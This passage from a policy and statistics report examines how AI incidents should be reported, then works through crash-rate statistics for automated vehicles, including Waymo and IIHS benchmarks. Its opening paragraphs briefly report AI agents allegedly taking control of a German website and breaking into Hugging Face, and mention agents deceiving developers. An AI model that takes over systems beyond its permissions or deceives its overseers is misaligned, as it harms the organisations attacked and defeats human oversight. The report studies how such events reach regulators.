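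Arnold and Llerena add that applying the threshold requires information that often only a report could provide. Nobody can tell whether an agent deceived its developer, or what an event means for future risk, without details of what the agent did and how the company set up the test. They think reporting should depend instead on whether an event is surprising, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a safety failure.

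OpenAI's reporting to the EU shows how unpredictable the current threshold is. In May 2026, thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and serious harm to property is hard to see. Yet Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that, according to the Commission, OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The two incidents may differ in ways that justify this, but an analyst counting reports would miss the second.

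Defenders of a high threshold reply that a low one would flood the regulator. The Commission's draft describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter against reports that need no action. The concern is realistic for very widely used systems. Suppose 40 million Europeans use a chatbot and one in 200 of them dies in a given year. If every user's death had to be reported, the regulator would receive 200,000 reports that year, about 550 a day, and nearly all of the deaths would have nothing to do with the chatbot. A reporting rule therefore has to require some evidence of a link, or at least an allegation of one.

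A flood of reports is much less plausible for frontier models in testing, because few companies build them and agents rarely break into other organisations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This is a reasonable argument against requiring approval for each model, but a weak one against requiring a short report, because reports can help show which risks are real. The Hugging Face break-in was also not a hypothetical harm, since it had already happened.

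A regulator could also require less detail about more events. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief reports for a broad category of events and fuller ones for the worst cases, and would let companies combine minor events in periodic summaries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every case in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions and to investigate the most serious in depth. The EU's Code of Practice already partly does this. Hennis notes that companies must consider "near misses" when they reassess risks, even though the AI Act never mentions them. But a regulator can learn from near misses recorded in a company's own files only if it can inspect those files.

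California's rules may change soon. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, argues that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to triage it. A lower reporting threshold would make triaging reports harder, so the state would probably need more staff as well as a longer form.

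## What the records allow a statistician to estimate

California's incident reports will cover only AI models, just as the reports under NHTSA's General Order cover only crashes with driving automation engaged. Reports like these can show what the incidents have in common, but not whether using the system makes harm more or less likely, because they contain no comparison group.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 crashes with a steering system engaged happened in rain. The system may handle rain badly, drivers may switch it on more often when it rains, or 30% of all crashes on those roads may happen in rain whether or not the system is steering. A statistician can't tell from these reports which explanation is right, and having 100,000 reports of the same kind wouldn't help.

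*A Comparison of Patterns and Contributing Factors*, by Yan, Huang and He, compared Level 2 crashes with ADS crashes in the General Order's data up to November 2022. It found that the level of automation, the speed limit and the vehicle's speed predicted the pattern of the crash. Engineers can use that finding, but the data contain no manual driving, so the study can't show whether either kind of system is safer than a human driver. Of 1,374 Level 2 reports, 92 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, redacted narratives and narratives with too little detail to use. Redaction alone removed 555 reports, so the analysis leaves out the crashes of any company that redacts all its narratives.

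What a statistician can estimate depends on which other data exist:

| Estimate | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents | Incidents with the system engaged / all incidents | One form for incidents with and without the system, and a check on its errors |
| Rate ratio (RR) | Rate with the system / rate without it | Incidents and exposure for both groups |
| Reporting odds ratio | Odds of one kind of report for the system / the same odds for other products | Reports on both groups, but no exposure |
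| Attributable fraction | (RR − 1) / RR | A trustworthy rate ratio above 1 |

### The share of incidents

Police forms are the natural source for estimating the share of crashes in which a system was engaged, because they also cover ordinary crashes. The estimate is wrong when officers enter the wrong answer, an error statisticians call misclassification.

In an invented example, police report 10,000 crashes in a year, and the system was engaged in 400 of them. Officers record it as engaged in only half of these, since many drivers don't mention it. They also wrongly record it as engaged in 1% of the other 9,600 crashes, perhaps because they mistake a lane warning for automated steering.

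| | Truly engaged | Not engaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form shows "engaged" | 200 | 96 | 296 |
| Form does not | 200 | 9,504 | 9,704 |
| **Total** | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The form shows a share of 2.96%, when the true share is 4%. The two figures are this close only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. An investigator who pulled the 296 files to look for a defect would find that about a third had nothing to do with the system, and would miss 200 real cases.

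False entries matter more when the system is rarely engaged in crashes, as may be the case in early counts for a new technology. If it had been engaged in only 40 of the 10,000 crashes, officers would correctly record 20 and wrongly add about 100, so five out of six recorded cases would be false.

A statistician who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (recorded share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

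= (0.0296 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.04

Nobody seems to have measured these rates for the automation fields on police forms, and a guess isn't accurate enough. Assuming a false positive rate of 2% instead of 1% would lower the corrected share from 4% to 2%.

Errors that depend on the outcome are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 5% of the crashes in the example are severe, with or without the system. Officers investigate severe crashes thoroughly and identify the system in all 20 severe crashes where it was engaged, but in only 180 of the 380 milder ones. Leaving the false entries aside, 10% of the crashes marked "engaged" would be severe, against about 5% of the rest. Crashes with the system engaged would appear twice as likely to be severe only because officers investigated severe crashes more thoroughly.

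A company's own account can push the errors the other way. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to code the narratives that companies file under the General Order. In 26 crashes, the separate field for the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The model identified only seven of these from the narratives, even though its instructions were to go by the geometry of the contact and ignore fault. Jang attributes this to the model drifting towards the companies' framing of events, and a human coder with only the narrative might well have done the same.

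A system's share of incidents, even if measured perfectly, indicates its risk only when compared with how much the system is used. For example, a system that accounts for 4% of crashes has a good record if it drives 10% of the miles, but a bad one if it drives 2%.

### Rate ratios

With exposure data for both groups, the statistician can divide one crash rate by the other. In another invented example, a maker's cars have 50 crashes in 10 million miles with the system engaged and 400 crashes in 100 million miles of manual driving.

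rate ratio = (50 / 10 million) / (400 / 100 million) = 5 per million / 4 per million = 1.25

The crash rate is 25% higher with the system on. But with only 50 crashes, the 95% interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.93 to 1.68. The system could be somewhat safer than manual driving or much more dangerous.

Now suppose that in ten of the 50 crashes the driver had taken over a few seconds before impact, and the company counts those ten as manual. The ratio becomes (40 / 10 million) / (410 / 100 million), or 0.98. Reclassifying the ten crashes makes the system look slightly better than the driver instead of 25% worse.

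Both ways of counting are biased if the system prompted the takeover. In one of the ten crashes, the system might sound an alarm one second before reaching a barrier and hand over to a driver who has no time to steer. Counting that crash as manual hides a failure of the system, and a system that always handed over just before impact would have a perfect record. In another, the system might give 15 seconds' notice of roadworks, and the driver might take over but then hit a cone while looking at a phone. Counting that crash against the system blames it for the driver's mistake, even though it gave the driver time to prepare. Sorting the crashes by whether the driver or the system started the takeover would only partly help, because a system that hands over whenever the road gets difficult leaves the difficult miles to the driver, which raises the manual rate. It seems best to publish both ratios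 and list the takeover crashes separately.

The miles also have to be comparable. In another invented example, cars crash twice per million miles on motorways and eight times per million in towns, whether or not a system is engaged, so the system has no effect on safety. Drivers use it for 9 million motorway miles and 1 million town miles, and have 26 crashes. They drive by hand for 30 million motorway miles and 70 million town miles, and have 620. The rates are 2.6 and 6.2 per million, so the ratio is 0.42, and the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that cars crash 58% less often with the system on. Goodall (2023), who studied one manufacturer's quarterly crash rates for Level 2 driving, warns that such rates can't be meaningfully compared with a baseline unless both use consistent definitions of crashes and exposure.

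A simpler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company counts the crashes of its own vehicles, so the human figure must also count vehicles. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An automated fleet that crashed as often as people do would look almost 80% worse if an analyst compared its crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate. In their paper on human benchmarks, Scanlon and colleagues list several earlier studies that made this error and say that it invalidates the comparison.

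### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so calculating a crash rate for any automated fleet depends on the operator publishing its mileage. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues knew of only one company, their employer Waymo, that had released both crash and mileage data for its fleet by December 2025.

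Waymo's latest figures, which run up to June 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
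| Airbag in the Waymo, or in the benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

To compare crashes of similar severity, Waymo uses outcomes that appear in both its own reports and police files, and it excludes minor scrapes from its headline results. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% figure is national, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit each city. The other benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes them slightly unfair to Waymo.

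For exposure, the benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because crash rates vary within a county. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco. The fleet began in areas with a lower crash rate than the county average, but after the commercial launch it drove mostly in denser areas, where the expected human rate was over 30% above the average. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a paper on Waymo's website, estimates that people who drove at the same places and times as the fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as drivers overall. Against that benchmark, the fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

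Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police files don't count untouched vehicles. This makes the comparison fair, but the published rate omits any crash that a Waymo causes without being touched.

Waymo did this work itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes and repeat the calculation. Outsiders still can't check some of the inputs. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports that it requests, and it marks a case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. The 95% reduction seems to be based on about three serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts, so it would fall to about 90% if late reports confirmed three more.

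One objection is that many of the cars are empty, so they have fewer people to injure however well they drive. Jang examined 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 44% of those with passengers and 14% of those without, compared with 66% of the human-driven crashes. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anybody in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied. This is a good answer, because airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

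Other critics think the benchmark is too easy. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the complaint in its headline. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or texting, and a passenger might reasonably expect a robotaxi to be safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It has made a partial comparison with a tougher benchmark in an insurance study with Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people in recent car models. Newer cars explain little of the difference, but the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful drivers.

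Waymo pools all its software versions to get enough miles. Pooling is reasonable for judging the fleet as a whole, but it could hide a bad update. A version that doubled the injury rate for 5 million miles would add three or four crashes to a total of about 180.

### The IIHS study

The comparison that IIHS mentioned in its comments to NHTSA came out in July 2026 as *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It found that driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. IIHS, which car insurers fund, paid for it. The study is more independent than Waymo's own work, but Waymo supplied the mileage, and two of the researchers had earlier written guidelines for such studies with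 Waymo staff.

To align severity, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. When no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. They counted "maybe" as yes. They also counted the automation as engaged if a safety driver had taken over at the last moment to avoid a collision.

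The result depends heavily on this filtering step. Before it, the sample held 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, about 1.8 times the human rate. Keeping only 64 of them puts Waymo's rate far below the human one. Some filter is clearly necessary, since people don't call the police about damage as minor as a scratched sensor. Waymo would only match the human rate if the researchers had wrongly discarded about 140 crashes, nearly half of those they removed. That seems very unlikely, but an error of 20 or 30 crashes is quite possible and would change the ratio noticeably.

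Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against fields that show whether the police had any involvement. The police were involved in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the clear cases. The percentages rise in the expected order, and the researchers take them as a sign that their method was conservative. But they discarded so many crashes as not reportable that 16% of that group, across all companies, is about 92 crashes. The three groups together contain about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers kept. Police involvement doesn't always lead to a crash report, so this doesn't overturn the result, but it makes it hard to accept that the method was conservative.

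The researchers matched exposure less closely than Waymo did. They left out motorways but used each city's whole urban area, without adjusting for where in it Waymo drives. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Streetsblog suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the study's data support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco data, compared with 43% in Los Angeles, where the same state threshold applies. The police around San Francisco probably record a smaller share of minor crashes, which makes the human crash rate there look lower than it is.

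The human benchmark probably also depends heavily on the area chosen. IIHS's human injury rate for the San Francisco area is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, about five times as high. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from the choice of area, since IIHS included Oakland and the suburbs while Waymo gave most weight to the busy streets where its cars work. Both comparisons still favour Waymo, with 76% fewer injury crashes on IIHS's figures and 90% fewer on Waymo's.

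The study can't show much about rare outcomes. There were no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate we would expect only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have none about a third of the time. The ratio for crashes with cyclists was 1.19, based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later data show 86% fewer crashes with injured cyclists, nine compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

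The results also apply only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 50 of the crashes the researchers kept involved vehicles from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, the researchers couldn't calculate its crash rate or tell whether its cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

### Reporting odds ratios

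Medical device reports lack any measure of exposure, but a statistician can still calculate whether one kind of problem is unusually common among a product's reports. In an invented example, a database holds these reports:

| | Misdiagnosis | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 30 | 70 |
| Other devices | 200 | 1,800 |

reporting odds ratio = (30 / 70) / (200 / 1,800) = 3.9

The odds that a report concerns a misdiagnosis are 3.9 times as high for AI devices. This ratio reflects reporting as well as risk, so it doesn't show that AI devices misdiagnose patients 3.9 times as often. Suppose the makers of AI devices had learned of 140 other problems and reported only half of them. With full reporting, the ratio would have been 1.9. A maker can therefore raise its ratio for misdiagnosis by failing to report other problems, such as broken screens. Publicity about AI errors can also raise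 the ratio.

The choice of comparison group can matter even more. Many AI devices make or support diagnoses, while the other devices include hip implants and infusion pumps, which don't. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 other reports concern diagnostic devices without AI, and 120 of those describe a misdiagnosis. Using only those 400 reports as the comparison group gives a ratio of (30 / 70) / (120 / 280) = 1, so the whole signal came from comparing diagnostic tools with products that do something else.

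### Comparing crashes with crashes

Researchers have used similar methods on crashes, either because mileage was missing or because they wanted to control for place and time. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles. The matched crashes were on the same type of road and at the same location, or within five miles if necessary, and the study controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. Dawn or dusk conditions were more common among the automated crashes (odds ratio 5.25, 95% interval 2.55 to 10.79), as was turning (1.99, 1.42 to 2.78). Rain (0.34) and rear-end crashes (0.46) were less common.

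Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles are generally safer than human-driven ones in most situations, but more likely to crash at dawn or dusk and when turning. Their method can't support either claim. Every vehicle in the data had crashed, so the odds ratios describe the mix of crashes. Suppose that, over the same distance, people have 20 turning crashes and 80 others, while an automated fleet has 10 turning crashes and 20 others. The fleet has half as many turning crashes, yet its odds ratio for turning is (10 / 20) / (20 / 80), or 2, because it has only a quarter as many other crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge in their methods that they aren't comparing crashes with non-crashes, and that the difference in exposure rules out a direct comparison. In their supplement, they call the frequency of accidents per distance travelled "crucial" to the study.

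Crash severity is also hard to compare, because companies testing automated vehicles in California had to report damage of any amount, while the human crashes came from a police database. The automated group therefore includes a larger share of minor crashes, which would make deaths look rare in it however well the cars drove. The odds ratio for a fatal outcome was 0.10, probably in part because of these reporting rules. The dawn and dusk result is fragile. Crashes matched by time of day mostly happen in similar light, so the estimate depends on the minority of sets in which the recorded light differed. Some of those differences could arise because companies and police officers describe the same light differently.

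Jang also compared the mix of crashes, but stated that the results don't measure risk and tried harder to compare crashes of similar severity. Jang compared 828 ADS incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, and accepted a difference only if it appeared under several definitions of a reportable crash. Two differences met this test. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The first result appears to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's finding on turning, but the two studies grouped turns differently and used different crashes, and Jang doesn't try to reconcile them.

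Jang's result for backing crashes depended on the definition of a severe crash. At first, the share of severe crashes that involved backing seemed to be 10.3 times as high for automated vehicles. But all of those backing crashes counted as severe only because the automated vehicle was towed. Operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the full data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. When Jang ignored tows of automated vehicles, no backing crashes counted as severe.

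For rear-end crashes, Jang used *quasi-induced exposure*, which estimates relative risk without mileage data. It assumes that the vehicles hit from behind are a fair sample of the traffic. If human drivers overall strike other vehicles as often as they are struck, a fleet that is struck in 100 crashes and strikes another vehicle in 12 strikes others at about 0.12 times the human rate. Jang's estimate was 0.121, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23.

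Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues consider this kind of method "likely ill-suited" to automated driving. The method needs a type of crash that the technology doesn't affect, and a system that does all the driving could affect every type. For example, a car that brakes abruptly would get hit from behind more often, so it would seem to have driven more miles than it did. Jang replies that automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact no more often than usual, so the data show no sign of this bias.

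The IIHS figures include mileage, so they allow a rough test of quasi-induced exposure, which assumes that vehicles are struck in proportion to the miles they travel. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos about 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the interval just includes no difference. Waymos struck another vehicle from behind twice and were struck from behind 13 times, so quasi-induced exposure would give a ratio of 0.15, compared with 0.09 based on miles. The assumption seems to have failed here, but the error made Waymo look worse than it was.

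### Attributable fractions and single cases

If a rate ratio is above 1 and the comparison is fair, the statistician can estimate what share of the harm is due to the system:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR = (1.25 − 1) / 1.25 = 20%

In the invented fleet with 50 crashes in 10 million engaged miles, manual driving would have produced 40 crashes over the same distance. The excess is 10 crashes, or 20% of the 50.

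It is tempting to say that the system caused ten of the crashes and had no part in the other 40. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained in *Conceptual problems in the definition and interpretation of attributable fractions* (1988) why this doesn't follow. The number of excess cases isn't the same as the number of cases that the exposure helped to cause. A system that prevents some crashes while causing others makes the difference easy to see:

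| Crashes the system caused | Crashes it prevented | Crashes without it | Crashes with it | Share of the 50 it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60% |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100% |

The attributable fraction is 20% in every row, and counts of crashes and miles cannot show which row is correct. The same difficulty arises when a machine affects only when an injury happens. Suppose every worker in a warehouse would eventually have injured their back, and the pace set by driverless carts makes each injury happen five years earlier. Over whole careers there are no excess injuries, although the carts contributed to all of them.

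For a single crash, the attributable fraction gives only a minimum for the probability that the system helped to cause it. If the rate ratio is right and the crash is typical, that probability is at least 20% and could be much higher. Some American courts have asked for a ratio above 2 before accepting that an exposure probably caused a particular person's illness, since a ratio of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 50%. But a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably played no part.

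A ratio below 1 doesn't show that the system was blameless either. Waymo's ratio was 0.32, but the IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to another five.

Statistics are more useful for single cases when the records describe the crash more precisely. Suppose the invented fleet's reports showed that 12 of the 50 crashes began when the car braked hard on a clear road, and that manual driving produced only ten such crashes in 100 million miles. The rate ratio for this type of crash is 12, and the attributable fraction is 92%. If the car's log for one of the 12 also shows that the system applied the brakes and the driver didn't, there is little doubt about what caused that crash, whereas the overall ratio of 1.25 could not have established its cause.

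## What the forms have in common, and the fields a better form needs

No form in use collects all the information needed for those estimates. The five kinds of form differ mainly in who fills them in and what that person can find out.

| | Police crash report | General Order report | Medical device report | Public AI incident database | Report under an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury, or damage above a set sum | A listed outcome, with the system engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash | Suspicion that the device contributed to serious harm, or a dangerous malfunction | A public claim that AI played a part in a harm | Serious harm that the system led to (EU), or a "critical safety incident" (US states) |
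| Reporter | Police officer | Carmaker, robotaxi firm or supplier | Usually the manufacturer | Volunteer editor or language model | Usually the company that built the system |
| Evidence the reporter can see | The scene, and what people there remember | Customers' calls and news, sometimes logs and video | Complaints, sometimes the device itself | News stories, lawsuits, official notices | The company's own logs, if it kept them |
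| Machine's state | Level engaged "at the time of the crash", in some states | Highest level engaged in the window | No field | Rarely known | Free text |
| Question about contribution | None for automation | None, so narrative only | Codes that are not on FDA's list of public fields | In some taxonomies | Free text |
| Exposure | Not on the form, though mileage estimates exist for traffic as a whole | None | None | None | None |
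| Access to the narrative | Varies by state | Public, unless the company claims confidentiality | Public | Public, with sources | Closed to public records requests in California |

A form can record what evidence the reporter had for each answer, though new fields won't give police officers the car's log or remove carmakers' interest in the result.

### Faults that recur

Several forms combine different facts in one field, as device reports do with "death" and the General Order does with "ADAS". An analyst then has to go back to the narrative to separate those facts, whereas separate fields can always be combined later.

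Some schemes also allow only one cause per event. Crash researchers assign a single "critical reason", and MIT's taxonomy requires a choice between human and AI. This works badly for Level 2 crashes, in which the driver and the system have often both failed.

"Unknown" also covers several kinds of ignorance that call for different responses. Better training might help when the reporter never asked, but when an answer is pending, somebody only needs to follow up.

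Agencies also change their codes without giving analysts a way to connect the new figures with the old. Britain has done better than most. Its police have recorded the factors contributing to each collision since 2005 in STATS19, the national collision record. The Department for Transport says a review recommended cutting the list from 79 factors to 36, and in 2024 the department published an analysis that mapped the old codes to the new ones.

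Even so, the change disrupted the figures. Research summarised in the Department for Transport's *Road safety factor recording* (2026) found clear shifts in how often different factors appeared, including a decrease in those related to speed. It attributed the shifts to differences in classification and recording, and possibly to real trends. The Department for Transport's *Road safety statistics* treats 2024 as a break in the series. A mapping from the old codes to the new ones can't predict which codes officers will choose.

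A better bridge is to have people code the same cases with both lists. In an invented example, officers code 1,000 crashes twice and choose the old speeding code 80 times and the new one 60 times. The national count is 800 under the old list one year and 630 under the new list the next. The new list would have given about 600 for the first year, so speeding has probably risen slightly, even though the raw counts fell by about a fifth.

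### Nine fields

Nine additions would deal with most of these faults. The table gives a case that shows the need for each, and the main cost.

| Field | Case that shows the need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | An update introduced the fault behind the missed pneumonia, and none of the codes recorded it | Small if software looks up the answer, large if a nurse or officer has to |
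| State at fixed times before the harm, and at the harm | In 43 Autopilot crashes, the automatic steering had switched off less than five seconds earlier | Somebody has to get the log |
| What the system did or advised | A car braked by itself on a clear interstate, which the model police form has no code for | A separate code list for each kind of system |
| What the person did in response | A driver fought the steering before a rollover, and the natural police code is "Over-Correcting/Over-Steering" | People who fear blame may shade their answers |
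| Contribution of each party, on a graded scale | Researchers assigned 94% of crashes to the driver alone | Training, and some disagreement between raters |
| Evidence for each grade: log, witness or inference | For most of 510 Tesla crashes, investigators relied mainly on the company's narrative | A few seconds |
| Separate codes for "not asked", "cannot be known" and "pending" | Michigan told its officers to enter "unknown" | Staff time to follow up pending answers |
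| Incident number shared across reports | NHTSA could not always tell that two companies were describing the same crash | A body to issue the numbers, and some loss of privacy |
| Link to exposure | Nobody can tell how much of the gap between Tesla's and Ford's crash counts comes from miles driven | Companies have to supply figures on use |

For a car, sensible times to record the system's state would be 30 seconds before impact, five seconds before, and at impact. The first matches the General Order's window, and the second would catch most late disengagements. A program that only gives advice needs different times, such as when it displayed its result and when somebody acted on it.

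*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a report for the British government on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends a related approach for the vehicle's own recorder. The recorder would log separately when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for and when it starts a manoeuvre to reach a safe state, so that investigators can measure the delay. It could also log a warning and the driver's takeover separately. Chapman notes that a severe crash can destroy the recording equipment, so some of the worst cases will have no log. Chapman adds that regulators have to weigh useful data against privacy and the cost of storage. Three snapshots would need far less storage than a continuous recording.

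The codes for what the system did should describe its behaviour without judging it, such as "braked", "steered", "flagged nothing" and "handed over control". A maker can enter "braked" without admitting a defect, so it has less reason to leave the field blank. Codes for the person's response could be equally plain, such as "followed it", "overrode it", "tried to override it", "did not respond" and "did not know it was there". The last code would fit the doctor who prescribed penicillin after reading a note that software had drafted.

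### Grading the contribution

Graded answers let reporters claim only what the evidence supports, whereas a yes/no question about contribution forces them to claim more than they know. The form could ask, "Would the harm probably have been avoided, or been less serious, if the system had behaved differently?" and repeat the question for each person or thing that may have played a part. Reporters would grade each one separately, so two contributors could both be "likely". The words "behaved differently" also cover a failure to act.

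Drug safety specialists have the longest experience with such scales. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, someone has to judge whether the medicine was responsible, usually without proof. One of the most common scales is WHO-UMC, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. Its grades are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", plus "conditional" for cases awaiting more information and "unassessable" for those that nobody can judge. Published guidelines describe the grades but leave much to the rater's judgement by design.

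Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, compared the WHO-UMC method with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of ten questions that leads the rater to a grade. Four experienced raters in Cape Town assessed 48 pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction, with two raters using each method on every pair. The raters using WHO-UMC chose the same grade for 34 pairs, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.61, while those using the flowchart agreed on 22, with a kappa of 0.27.

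Explicit questions produced less agreement than open judgement, partly because one doubtful answer can send a case down the wrong branch of a flowchart. Two of the questions caused most of the trouble, and one pharmacist gave seven of the nine positive answers to one of them. The raters also didn't know how to proceed when the patient had died, when nobody had stopped the drug, or when a second drug was under suspicion. Incidents with automated systems would constantly raise the same problems, since the person using the system is nearly always a second suspect. A form for machines should therefore probably define its grades, give examples and leave out the flowchart.

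The raters' disagreements on WHO-UMC also matter for how analysts count. The raters differed on 14 pairs, seven of them between "possible" and "unlikely" and only four between "probable" and "possible". Of the 96 ratings, 19 were "probable" or higher and 49 were "possible" or higher. The second total is about two and a half times the first, so an agency should publish both rather than choose one.

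Other tests of these scales have been less encouraging. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), a clinical pharmacist and three pharmacy students applied ten methods to 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital. WHO-UMC tied for the best agreement, but its kappa was only 0.36, and the average for the ten was 0.27. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool* reports a kappa of 0.43 when the tool's own developers applied it to 37 published case reports.

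These figures are rough because the samples are small. Still, the Cape Town raters were specialists from one university department working from standardised summaries, while the people who code crash and hospital reports probably have more in common with the students. For a new scale for machines, 0.5 in ordinary use would be a good result. It could score lower, because it is hard to judge what would have happened otherwise. *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool* reports a kappa of 0.31 among six reviewers who judged whether 50 drug reactions could have been avoided.

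Programs are easier to retest than drugs. Most of the drug methods give weight to what happens when the patient stops the medicine and takes it again, but doctors can seldom risk restarting it. Anyone with the scan and the right version of the program can run it again as often as they like, and can try the previous version too.

British police already grade the causes of road accidents on a large scale. Officers mark each factor as "very likely" or "possible" and can link several to one road user, according to the Department for Transport's *Guide to contributory factors for reported road casualties Great Britain*. They don't have to complete a full investigation first, and usually rely on what they can see at the scene. Transport Scotland's *Road safety factors (previously contributory factors)* describes the results as "largely subjective". Officers can therefore use a two-grade scale at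 the roadside, but their grades shouldn't be treated as findings.

It would be better for the first reporter to enter the facts and, if they wish, a provisional grade of the machine's contribution, and for someone with access to the log to grade it later. The database should keep both grades, because the difference between them shows how far to trust provisional grades in cases that are never reviewed.

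### Missing answers and links to other records

The WHO-UMC scale is also a precedent for separating kinds of ignorance. Raters in Cape Town agreed fairly well on which cases were "unassessable" (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and less well on "probable" (0.55) and "possible" (0.60). Mouton and colleagues asked them not to use "conditional", the code for pending answers, so the study doesn't show how well such a code works.

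On an electronic form, every field about the machine should start as "not asked", so that an officer who skips one still leaves a truthful record. Because "pending" will otherwise come to mean "unknown", it should require a date, after which the software reminds somebody to replace it with an answer or with "cannot be known".

A shared incident number would let each party report only what it knows. The officer could describe the scene, the hospital the injury, and the carmaker the software, and an analyst could combine their reports. But linked records make people easier to identify, so hospitals that report incidents in confidence would need to keep the key to the numbers or give it to a body that releases only linked data without names.

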